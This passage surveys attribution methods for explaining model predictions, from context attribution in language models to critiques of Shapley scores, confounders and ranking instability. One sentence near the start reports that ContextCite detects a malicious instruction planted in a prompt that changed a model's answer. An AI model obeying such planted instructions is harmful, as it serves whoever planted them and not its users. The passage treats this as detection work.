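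Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries. They removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log probability of a statement fell. With 32 masked prompts, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradient sizes and text similarity. When a malicious instruction planted in the context had changed the answer, it got the top score more than 95% of the time.

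ContextCite's lead depends on the model. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compares it with AttriBoT, a fast approximation of leave-one-out, by removing the top-scoring segment on three datasets. Removing ContextCite's choice caused the larger fall on all three datasets with Llama 3 8B, but removing AttriBoT's did so with Qwen 3 8B.

These scores are for finding the sentences that led the model to make a statement, whereas a citation should support the statement. If the model misreads a sentence and writes something false, the misread sentence should score high even though it does not support the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used this difference to detect errors. They showed Llama-3-8B only the top-scoring sentences and asked whether its answer followed from them. This separated right answers from wrong ones better than showing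 it the whole context.

### Words that work together

A linear fit gives each word a single score, which is a problem for a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) points out that single-word methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although the praise comes from the two words together.

SPEX searches for groups of interacting features. It writes the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each possible group. Each term has a fixed size, and its sign flips whenever another feature in the group is masked. A prompt with 100 features has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, but nearly all are close to zero. SPEX chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver reconstruct a garbled message, and decodes the model's outputs to find the large terms. It can handle about 1,000 features, compared with about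 20 for earlier interaction methods.

Kang and colleagues tested the fitted formula on new random maskings of the input and calculated R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the formula predicts. On long inputs, SPEX did up to about 20% better than single-feature methods. For one question with a context of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

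They also used SPEX to examine a mistake GPT-4o mini made on a variant of the trolley problem. The trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever, but the model rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". This fits their suggestion that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

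*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of model calls about tenfold by using the fact that when a large group of features has an important joint effect, its smaller subgroups usually do too. Boosted trees learn such nested effects well, so ProxySPEX fits trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and extracts the interactions from them. Its R² was about 15–25% higher than a sparse linear fit's, and the gap grew with the number of masks because the linear fit stopped improving. The method works less well if the interactions are not nested, and a list of interactions is harder to read than a list of scores.

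Butler and colleagues also note that SHAP scores can have a negative R² on this test, meaning they predict the output worse than always guessing its average. In the example with three ferry sentences, the equally weighted fit has an R² of 0.43 and the Shapley scores have one of −0.90. The Shapley scores do worse because they must match the outputs for the full and empty prompts, even if this makes them fit the prompts in between badly. The test therefore favours methods that fit randomly masked prompts, so a poor result does not show that the Shapley scores divide the prediction wrongly.

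### Long answers and reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before the final answer, and these steps can hide the influence of the prompt. Once the model has written "7 × 8 = 56", it can copy the 56 into its answer. Removing the prompt sentence that supplied the 7 then barely changes the probability of that answer.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, deal with this by scoring each generated token against both the prompt and the earlier generated tokens, then adding up the influence along every path from the prompt to the answer. Suppose 10% of the influence on the final answer comes directly from a prompt sentence and 90% comes from a reasoning step, and 80% of the influence on that step comes from the same sentence. The sentence's total is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, while its direct score would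 be only 0.1. Their framework, CAGE, improved the faithfulness of existing methods by up to 40% on average.

Another approach scores the reasoning steps themselves. A straightforward way to do this is to add the steps one by one, force the model to answer after each, and record how the probability of the correct answer changes. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) argues that this underrates steps that help only indirectly, such as restating the problem or ruling out a wrong approach, and uses Integrated Gradients instead.

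*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, a method that deletes each sentence of the question and each reasoning step in turn. One pass after each deletion gives the new log probability of every later step, so the number of passes grows linearly with the number of steps, even though the method scores every pair. To test the rankings, the researchers removed up to 20% of the earlier text, starting with the highest-ranked parts, and measured how far the log probability of later text fell. The table shows the area under the resulting curve for school mathematics problems (higher is better).

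| Source of the ranking | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| Thought Anchors (sentence masking) | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| Asking GPT-OSS-120B, with an example | 136 | 143 | 62 | 72 |
| Asking the model itself, better of two prompts | 107 | 118 | 61 | 67 |

The order was similar on four other datasets, although Thought Anchors came slightly ahead for one model on logic puzzles. Some of AttriCoT's lead over Thought Anchors comes from the test, which measures the same quantity as AttriCoT. Thought Anchors measures changes in the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The gap between masking steps and asking the model which steps matter is larger, which suggests that a model's own list is a poor substitute for masking.

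AttriCoT keeps the later steps fixed after a deletion, so it cannot show whether the model would have reached the same answer by another route. Other methods have the model regenerate those steps, which takes far more computation.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines masking with a backward pass and has the best recent results for tracing a long response back to the prompt. It runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy in which end-of-sequence tokens replace all the text to be scored, with the same reasoning and answer in both runs. It then divides the difference in log probability among the prompt's tokens, using rules similar to DeepLIFT's, and the scores satisfy completeness.

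One test of DeltaTrace on Qwen3-8B used problems whose answer depends on a chain of variable assignments. DeltaTrace's top-ranked tokens included 88% of the relevant text, compared with 79% for AttnLRP, 77% for a recent method called FlashTrace and 30% for a perturbation baseline. But on 48 questions that required combining facts, AttnLRP found all the supporting sentences for 42 and DeltaTrace for 41.

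### What the scores cost and what they miss

The number of model calls varies widely between masking methods. These are the approximate numbers for a prompt with 100 features, at the settings tested in the methods' papers.

| Method | Model calls | Finds interactions |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 32–256 | No |
| Leave-one-out | 100 | No |
| ProxySPEX | 1,300–5,300 | Yes |
| SPEX | 20,000 | Yes |

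Leave-one-out requires many model calls when the features are the tokens of a long document. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove that the number of calls need not grow with the length of the prompt. Their method fades many tokens slightly at once and uses the resulting changes in the output to estimate the effect of removing each token completely. Halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles the number of calls. The guarantee holds only if the output changes smoothly enough as tokens fade, and researchers have not agreed on how to remove a token partially. Liaw and colleagues reduce other tokens' attention to it, which requires access to the model's internals, and they tested the method only on a small retrieval task. Because the method estimates leave-one-out scores, it also gives duplicated sentences a score of zero.

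A passage may also score near zero because it duplicates a fact the model learned in training, so the model can answer without it. Trinh and colleagues tested this by training models further on documents that contained some of the passages in their prompts. Across four methods and three models, the agreement between passage rankings before and after this training was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. Scores from the best method identified which passages the model had been trained on with 52% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

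Trinh and colleagues call such low scores unfaithful. That seems too strong if the score is meant to show how much the answer depends on having the passage in the prompt, since removing it changes little. But their result is a good reason not to discard a low-scoring passage as irrelevant, especially if someone needs it to verify the answer.

Masked prompts can also be unlike anything the model normally receives. Deleting a sentence may leave "he" without a referent, and deleting half the sentences can make a document incoherent. SPEX and ProxySPEX insert mask tokens, which BERT-style models encounter in training but most chat models do not. DeltaTrace's reference replaces whole passages with end-of-sequence tokens, which is even more unusual. As with marginal absence, the output on such inputs may be arbitrary. Removing many sentences at once makes the prompt less natural, but it finds duplicates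 that removing one at a time misses.

Testing a specific suspicion directly is often more useful than computing a full set of scores. Someone who thinks the ferry answer depends on the two timetable sentences can change both to 10 am and run the model again. The new prompt reads naturally, and the test handles both the duplication and any change of wording. Bilodeau and colleagues argue more generally that once a user has defined the question precisely, running the model repeatedly can answer it better than many complex attribution methods.

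## What can and cannot be inferred from a score

Many people read a positive score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the prediction. A model with a single feature shows that this does not follow. Suppose a model predicts the benefit of a drug from the dose x, where 0 means no drug and 1 means the largest dose in the data:

f(x) = 4x(1 − x)

A model predicts a benefit of 4x(1 − x), where x is the dose as a fraction of the largest dose. The predicted benefit rises from 0 to a peak of 1 at x = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. For a patient with x = 0.75, it is 0.75. If the reference is no drug, completeness gives the dose a score of +0.75, because no other feature can account for any of the difference. Despite this positive score, the slope at that dose is 4 − 8x = −2, and raising the dose to x = 0.8 lowers the predicted benefit to 0.64.

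The score is correct, since this dose is better than none. A doctor considering a higher dose needs a different comparison, and no single reference provides it for every patient. The doses x and 1 − x have the same predicted benefit, so they get the same score whatever the reference is, but the curve slopes in opposite directions at those two doses. For this curve, the sign of the score therefore gives the right direction for exactly half of all doses, which is no better than chance.

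### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen with any method that has two common properties. They treat reading scores as a hypothesis test. A user sees the scores for one input and chooses between two statements about the model, such as "a small increase in this feature raises the output" and "a small increase lowers it". The user may apply any rule to the scores to make this choice, including one that involves chance.

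Sensitivity is the probability that the rule chooses the first statement when it is true, and specificity is the probability that it chooses the second when that one is true. Both refer to the worst case, meaning the model on which the rule does worst. A user who ignores the scores and picks the first statement 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The theorem says that no rule can do better than this kind of guessing:

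specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The theorem requires the method to satisfy completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. The theorem also requires that the user cannot rule out piecewise linear models whose behaviour near the input is unrelated to their behaviour farther away.

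Integrated Gradients and Shapley scores with marginal absence have both properties, and the set of possible neural networks is rich enough for the theorem to apply. Shapley scores with conditional absence can violate the linearity condition, because they can assign nonzero scores to features the model doesn't use. This is no reason to trust them more on this question, because they equal the marginal scores when the features are independent, and the theorem then applies to them too.

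A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so the set of linear models is not rich enough. If age has a score of 1.0 in a linear model for a patient who is 20 years above the reference, its coefficient must be 0.05 per year.

### Why the proof works

Two small models are enough to show the idea. Each has one feature, with an input of 1 and a reference of 0:

- A(x) = x
- B(x) = 3x up to x = ½, and 2 − x after that

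Both models output 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so by completeness the feature's score is 1 in each. Near the input, A's output rises and B's falls. Any rule that uses only the score must choose "rises" with the same probability p for both models. Its sensitivity is at most p because A rises, and its specificity is at most 1 − p because B falls.

The full proof extends this to many features by using models that are sums of one-feature functions. Linearity then allows one score to be adjusted without changing the others. A feature's score is its function's value at the input minus the function's average over the reference data. If a quarter of the reference rows lie outside the neighbourhood that the user cares about, raising the function by 4 in those rows raises its average by 1 and lowers the score by 1, without changing the model's behaviour near the input. Any local behaviour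 can therefore have any score, provided some of the reference data lie outside the neighbourhood.

### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to two practical tasks, and the same bound applies to both. One is recourse, which means telling a person, such as someone refused a loan, how to change a feature to get a better outcome. The other is finding spurious features, where an auditor wants to know whether the output near a given input depends on something it should not, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray.

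The size of a feature's score does not show how sensitive the output is to that feature near the input. On the earlier curve that rises to 1 and then stays flat, the feature scores 1 at an input of 2, where small changes to it do not affect the output. At the largest dose of the drug, the dose scores zero because the predicted benefit is 0, the same as with no drug, but the slope there is −4, as steep as anywhere on the curve.

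When absent features are replaced by fixed reference values or by draws from their marginal distribution, a nonzero exact Shapley score proves that changing the feature alone changes the output for at least one setting of the other features. If changing the feature never affected the output, the null-player axiom would make its score zero. A score estimated by sampling supports the same inference only if its difference from zero is larger than the sampling error.

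Even a method designed for recourse cannot always give useful advice and also give similar scores to similar inputs. A bank might approve loans only below 10,000 dollars, because the risk is small, or above 50,000 dollars, because it then requires security. An applicant for 29,000 dollars should ask for less, and an applicant for 31,000 should ask for more, so the advice has to reverse somewhere in between. If the score changes abruptly there, two nearly identical applicants get opposite advice. If it changes smoothly, it passes through zero and gives no advice to someone who needs it.

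### What happened with trained networks

The proof uses specially constructed models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether attribution scores are easier to interpret for networks trained on tabular and image data. They used the scores to answer questions about recourse and spurious features, and compared the answers with the networks' actual behaviour. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as chance. Methods that rely on the model's behaviour close to the input, such as the gradient, sometimes did better on the tabular data.

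For most users this is more worrying than the theorem, because nobody designed these networks to make attribution fail. But the experiments concern only what happens when a feature changes near the input, so they do not show that the same scores would fail at other tasks, such as explaining why a prediction differs from the average.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. The user decides which features may change, by how much, and how large a change in the output matters, then draws random inputs from that range and runs the model on them. For the drug, one extra run at a dose of 0.8 is enough. For a model with ten features, even 20,000 runs would be far fewer than the roughly 100,000 needed to compute exact Shapley scores with 100 reference rows.

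Direct queries also have limits. If the model behaves differently in only one ten-thousandth of the range, 20,000 random inputs have a 14% chance of missing that part. Like any method that fills in features, direct queries may test impossible cases. And 20,000 runs take little compute for a model of loan defaults but a lot for a large language model with a long prompt.

### How much the theorem rules out

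Some later papers describe the theorem inaccurately. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes scores for groups of features, presents it as a result about complex functions with many linear pieces that leaves users without a clear way forward. But the theorem doesn't require many pieces, since Model B has only two, and users can still query the model.

Scores can still contain information about local behaviour. Sensitivity and specificity are worst-case figures, so a single awkward model in the set is enough to lower them, and the theorem does not establish how common such models are. An analyst who knows more about the model can infer more from its scores. Lenders, for instance, sometimes force a model's output to rise with income. The direction of income's effect is then already known, and the score is needed only to show how much of the difference from the reference is due to income.

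*Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023) argues that researchers can prove their techniques work in simple settings, where people hardly need explanations, but can guarantee little of use for deep networks with many features. This seems a fair description of the guarantees, but in practice an analyst can often find out whether a model is simple near a particular input by changing the top few features slightly and comparing the resulting predictions with the scores.

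### The objection from logic

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, criticise Shapley scores on different grounds. They start from sufficient sets of features. A set is sufficient if fixing its features at their current values guarantees the predicted class, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature breaks the guarantee. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

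The simplest counterexample in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) is a model with three yes/no features. It outputs 1 if "x₁ and x₂" or "not x₁ and x₃" is true, and 0 otherwise. A bank could use such a rule to require a payslip from employed applicants and a guarantor from unemployed ones. All eight combinations of feature values are equally likely, so the average output is ½.

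One applicant is employed and has a guarantor but no payslip, so the model refuses the loan. Being employed without a payslip is enough for refusal, so the guarantor is irrelevant. Another applicant is employed and has both a payslip and a guarantor, so the model approves the loan. This approval has two minimal sufficient sets, employment with the payslip and the payslip with the guarantor, so all three features are relevant.

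| Applicant | Employment | Payslip | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payslip, refused: Shapley score | −1/4 | −3/8 | +1/8 |
| No payslip, refused: relevant? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both documents, approved: Shapley score | 0 | +3/8 | +1/8 |
| Both documents, approved: relevant? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The guarantor has a positive score for the refused applicant because the Shapley calculation includes orders in which the guarantor joins before employment, when it still raises the chance of approval. Once employment is present, the guarantor adds nothing. For the approved applicant, employment scores zero because it raises the output by ¼ when only the payslip is already present and lowers it by ¼ when only the guarantor is, and these effects cancel.

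Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features to find out how common such mismatches are. Each function has 16 possible inputs, so there are about a million predictions. Their headline figures count a function if the mismatch occurs at any of its inputs. The rates per prediction, which can be calculated from the same counts, are much lower.

| Mismatch | Functions with at least one case | Cases per 100 predictions |
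|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 74.6 |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0 |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 4.1 |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score | 1.90% | 0.16 |

Irrelevant features therefore commonly get small non-zero scores but rarely rank at the top. But most of these functions are arbitrary patterns of zeros and ones that training on real data would not produce, so the rates may differ in practice.

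### Replies to the logical objection

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), which continues the same research, anticipates the objection that the examples are small and artificial. It responds that the number of counterexamples is already very large. This does not fully answer the objection, because they are all of the same artificial type.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows that misleading scores are not confined to models with yes/no features. It constructs models with real-valued features, including continuous models, that have the same problem. In one model, which is not continuous, the output equals x₁ when x₁ is at least ½ and otherwise depends on x₂. At the input (1, 1), changing x₂ has no effect and even a small change in x₁ changes the output. Yet x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores ½. Like the yes/no examples,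 these models were designed to produce misleading scores.

The other, stronger reply is that Shapley scores have more than one definition. *Explainability is Not a Game*, the journal version of the argument, gives the example of a college that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student does. One of its decision trees predicts 1 for every honours student. For other students, it predicts 7 for arts students from urban homes, 4 for other arts students and 0 for everyone else. For an honours student from an urban home who studies science, only a change in honours status could change the prediction, but honours status has a Shapley score of 0, while the urban home scores +1/12 and science scores −1/2.

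These scores explain the predicted number, which averages 1.42 over all combinations. To explain why the model predicts exactly 1, we should instead score an output that is 1 when the model predicts 1 activity and 0 otherwise. That output depends only on honours status, which scores +½, while the other two features score 0. Matching the output to the question removes this counterexample, but the loan example remains one because its output is already yes or no.

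Defenders of SHAP tend to appeal to experience. Christoph Molnar's blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* objects to "perfectionist" criticism. In his experience, SHAP, permutation importance and partial dependence plots usually give a coherent picture of the same model, though he admits this evidence is anecdotal. Other researchers acknowledge SHAP's limitations but point to discoveries in leading journals that relied on it. Létoffé and colleagues, who quote them, reply that popularity does not establish rigour and want those discoveries reassessed.

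Neither side's argument settles the matter. A method can be useful on average and still fail in the case a doctor or loan officer has to decide. But Létoffé and colleagues explicitly use "misleading" in a special sense, for a score that is zero for a relevant feature or non-zero for an irrelevant one. By that definition, even a correctly calculated average of a feature's contributions can be misleading, because relevance measures something else. The counterexamples are best understood as a warning against using a Shapley score to infer what guarantees a particular decision, such as a loan refusal.

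### Scores built on guarantees

Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping Shapley's formula but changing the value function, so that v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. For the refused applicant, employment and the payslip each score ½ and the guarantor scores 0. For the approved applicant, the payslip scores 2/3, and employment and the guarantor score 1/6 each. A feature now scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The scores are never negative, so they show which features help guarantee a prediction but not which features count against it.

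The guarantee is so strict that a feature counts as relevant even if it changes the class in only one of a million combinations. For a model with a numerical output, the analyst must also decide how small a change to ignore. Checking the guarantee is hard for complex models, so the group's software, nuSHAP, can check it on a sample instead. A set of features then counts as sufficient if every sampled row that matches the case on those features gets the same prediction. If the sample is the training data and no other row has exactly the patient's blood pressure, blood pressure alone will count as sufficient. Rare values cause the same problem for conditional Shapley scores.

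Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that emphasises the top three features. A value of 1 means the rankings agree, and 0 means they share no top features. The average was 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers, 0.70 for a small logic puzzle, 0.37 for census data on income, and 0.0 for images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the two tools' results are essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong for the first two datasets. Low overlap cannot show which tool is right, because the tools measure different things, but it does show that a user who wants to know what guarantees a prediction cannot use SHAP's ranking in place of nuSHAP's.

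### From the model to the world: suppressors

Even with a perfect description of the model, a patient who wants to recover or a scientist who wants to know what is related to a disease must still work out what that description implies about the disease itself. Suppressors are an example of how this inference can go wrong.

Let z be the amount by which a patient's temperature exceeds the normal level, and let this be the outcome to predict, so y = z. The thermometer has an error s that is unrelated to the patient. The model has two features, the reading x₁ = z + s and the known error x₂ = s. The best model is

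f = x₁ − x₂

which recovers z exactly. Suppose a patient is 1 degree above normal and the thermometer reads 2 degrees too high, so x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2. With a reference of zero for both features, the reading scores +3 and the error scores −2. The thermometer's error thus gets a large negative score, although it is independent of the patient's temperature.

Averaging over patients to get a global ranking does not remove the problem. If z and s follow normal distributions with the same spread, the average absolute score is 0.80 for the error and 1.13 for the reading, so the error gets 41% of the total. A worse thermometer makes its error appear more important, with the share rising to 49% if the error varies three times as much as the patients' temperatures do.

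Conditional absence shrinks the error's score but doesn't make it zero. With equal spreads, a reading of 3 on its own suggests a temperature 1.5 degrees above normal, and the error on its own suggests nothing about the temperature. The scores become +1.25 for the reading and −0.25 for the error. The error still gets a score because it adds information when combined with the reading.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) describe the general structure, in which the outcome and the suppressor both influence a third feature, here the reading. An optimal model must use the suppressor to remove the unwanted variation. They review earlier theory and experiments in which popular attribution methods systematically gave importance to suppressors, in both linear and nonlinear models. Their own experiment, with watermarks on photographs, suggests that visually prominent features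 can get high scores whatever their statistical role.

Under some definitions in the reviewed work, a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. This requirement is sensible for a scientist looking for features related to a disease, but bad for someone auditing the model, because f subtracts x₂, the thermometer's error, and a score of zero would hide this. Removing x₂ would also make the predictions worse. The best prediction from the reading alone is half the reading, which leaves half of the variance in temperature unexplained. The model is therefore right to use the thermometer's error, even though a doctor may find it absurd to see it near the top of a ranking.

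An analyst can check for suppressors by testing whether each high-scoring feature is associated with the outcome on its own. If it is not, the score does not mean that the feature predicts the outcome by itself. Suppression is one possible reason for the high score, and an interaction between features is another. For example, if the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two independent, evenly split binary features is 1, and 0 otherwise, neither feature is associated with the outcome alone, but together they determine it. In both cases, the feature is useful only alongside another feature, which the analyst has to identify.

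### Confounders and mediators

A feature can be associated with the outcome without affecting it. A confounder, which is a variable that influences both a feature and the outcome, can even give a score the opposite sign from the true effect. Suppose a hospital's patients stay 4 days if their illness is mild and 8 days if it is severe, and half the cases are severe. A drug shortens either stay by 1 day, and doctors give it to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

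A model that has the drug but not severity as an input will predict 6.2 days for patients who get the drug and 4.8 days for those who do not. With an untreated patient as the baseline, the drug's score is +1.4 days. The score is correct for the model, and the model's predictions are correct on average for both groups. But a hospital that withdrew the drug to shorten stays would lengthen them by a day for every patient who had been getting it. If the model also included severity, the drug's score would be −1.0 days, matching its effect.

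Adding more features does not always help, because some may be mediators, which are variables through which another feature affects the outcome. Suppose smoking raises the chance of lung damage from 10% to 60%, lung damage adds 4 days to a hospital stay, and smoking affects the stay in no other way. A model that includes both features can predict the stay from lung damage alone. If it does, smoking has a marginal score of zero for every patient, even though preventing smoking would shorten the stay by an average of 2 days for people who would otherwise have smoked. If the model left out lung damage, smoking would score +2.0 compared with not smoking.

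To estimate these two effects, an analyst should therefore include severity and leave out lung damage. The data alone cannot show which variable to include, since each is associated with both the feature and the length of stay. The analyst has to know that severity comes before the drug and that lung damage comes after smoking. Causal Shapley scores can use this knowledge only if the analyst supplies it, and even then they cannot correct for a confounder that nobody recorded.

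### A published misreading

Even careful researchers can treat a score as a measure of effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 *Nature* study in which researchers calculated Shapley scores for the eligibility rules of cancer trials. They took a score close to zero to mean that the rule had no effect on the trial's result. This is a causal claim because it implies that dropping the rule would not change the result.

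A score near zero does not justify dropping a feature. In the earlier game, where v is 0 with neither feature, 10 with either one alone and 0 with both, each feature scores zero. Suppose the features are two eligibility rules and v is the change in the trial's measured result. If the organisers drop one rule because it scores zero, the result moves by 10. The score averages a rule's effect over the orders in which it joins before or after the other, but the organisers have to decide about one rule while most of the others stay in place.

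The study's conclusion may still be correct for many of its rules. An analyst can check each rule by repeating the analysis without it, keeping the other rules as the trial would apply them. The result describes the existing data and may not hold in a future trial. If the data come from past patients whose doctors chose their treatments, severity can distort the comparison, as it did for the drug, and the analyst has to adjust for severity or randomise the treatment.

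## Why rankings differ between methods and between retrained models

A global ranking depends on how the analyst combines scores from many cases, on the attribution method, and on which of many equally good models training happened to produce.

### From scores to a ranking

A summary plot shows the individual scores that the usual average of absolute scores hides. Each feature has a row, and each case is a dot in that row, placed at its score for the feature and coloured by the feature's value. A rare complication with large scores therefore appears as a few dots far to one side. But software usually sorts the rows by mean absolute score and displays only the first 10 or 20, which can leave the complication off the plot.

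SAGE ranks features by how much they improve the model's accuracy instead of how far they move its output. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, keep the Shapley formula and change the value function to

v(S) = average loss when always predicting the mean − average loss when the model has only the features in S

where the loss is a measure of error such as the squared error. The SAGE values add up to the total reduction in loss.

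Suppose three independent features affect a hospital model's predictions of length of stay. Half the patients have a common condition, which adds half a day, and not having it subtracts half a day for the rest. A rare complication adds 10 days for 1% of patients. Both effects are real. The third feature, whether the patient's record number is odd, has no connection with length of stay, but the model has overfitted and adds or subtracts a day depending on it.

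| Feature | Score for an affected patient | Mean absolute score | SAGE value (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record number | ±1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Common condition | +0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Rare complication | +9.9 | 0.20 | 0.99 |

The two rankings are exact opposites. The record number moves the predictions most but makes them worse. The complication comes last by mean absolute score because 99% of patients don't have it, and first in SAGE because squared error penalises large mistakes heavily. Someone looking for features the model should not use needs the ranking by mean absolute score, and someone deciding which data are worth collecting needs the SAGE ranking.

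SAGE can also reveal faulty data. When Covert and colleagues shifted the month column by one in the test data of a bank's marketing model, the column's SAGE value fell sharply. But a shortcut that works in the test data will get a high value, because it improves accuracy there.

The definition of SAGE uses conditional absence, so it can credit a feature the model ignores, as *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) points out. In practice, Covert and colleagues use marginal absence, which avoids this problem but creates unrealistic inputs.

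### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Nearly all thought the sizes of scores from different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

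The study turned these habits into six measures. Suppose one method's top three features, in order, are income (+), debt (−) and age (+), and another's are debt (−), income (+) and savings (+). Feature agreement is 2/3 because the lists share two features, and sign agreement is also 2/3 because the signs of those two match. Rank agreement is 0 because no feature has the same position in both lists, so signed rank agreement, which requires the same position and sign, is also 0. The other two measures compare how the methods order a chosen set of features. One uses a rank correlation, and the other uses the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

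Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to models of criminal risk, credit, news topics and photographs. They used enough samples that adding more barely changed the scores, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement between methods. On the news texts, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same image regions, while the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, was 0.001. Feature agreement was higher on the criminal-risk data, but this means little because those data have only seven features, so any two top-five lists must share at least three.

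Many of these conflicts arise because the methods measure different things. On the criminal-risk data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. Each method in the first pair disagreed strongly with both methods in the second, even for logistic regression. The two pairs should differ, because the first measures slopes and the second measures contributions.

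*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example, in which four methods explain one network's prediction that a patient has diabetes. The gradient ranks a measure of family history first. In the SHAP explanation, the patient's body mass index of 31.3 counts against diabetes, while in LIME and Integrated Gradients it counts in favour. The choice of reference value may explain the difference in sign. The average index in this dataset is about 32, so the patient is slightly below average but far above zero, a common reference for Integrated Gradients.

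An analyst who finds such a conflict should first give both methods the same output, reference and features, then see what disagreement remains. Few practitioners seem to do this. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreement in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve it, and two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. Choosing the more intuitive explanation is especially risky when checking whether the model is doing something unreasonable.

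Explanation methods can also agree with each other and still be wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between methods to the training objective, which may produce a model that is easier to explain but doesn't guarantee that the explanations are correct.

### The Rashomon effect

Retraining a model can change the feature ranking even when the attribution method and its settings stay the same. Many equally accurate models may exist for the same data, each relying on different features. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect.

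A credit model might use income (x₁) and debt-to-income ratio (x₂), both scaled to a variance of 1, with the ratio reversed so that higher is better. Suppose their correlation is 0.8 and the outcome is exactly x₁ + x₂. The model 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ makes income three times as important as the ratio, and 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ does the opposite, yet each explains 97% of the variance in the outcome. If the features were uncorrelated, each model would explain only 75%, and the loss of accuracy would be much easier to notice. Moving d from one of the true coefficients to the other adds 2d²(1 − ρ) to the mean squared error, where ρ is the correlation. As ρ approaches 1, the models become hard to tell apart by their accuracy.

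Boosted trees, which fit each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones, tend to exaggerate such differences. If the first tree splits on income, it removes much of the error that the ratio could also have explained, so later trees are less likely to split on the ratio. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, derive an idealised gap of 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 5.3 at a correlation ρ of 0.9. In their experiments the gap was only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth. The trees in a random forest aren't fitted to each other's errors, so such differences tend to average out.

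### Why no ranking can satisfy everyone

Caraker and colleagues define three properties that a user might want from a ranking:

- Faithful: it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a higher score.
- Stable: it is the same for every retrained model.
- Complete: it decides the order of every pair. This is unrelated to the completeness of scores.

Suppose income scores higher than the ratio in one model and lower in another. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say income above the ratio. A stable ranking must then keep that order for the second model, but a faithful ranking of the second model must place the ratio above income. So no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful to both models.

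Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is about what scores reveal about a single model, whereas this one is about several models. The proof is short because it assumes that two models disagree, and it follows almost immediately that one list can't match both. How much this matters in practice depends on how often retrained models disagree, and the evidence on that is more mixed than the paper's summary suggests.

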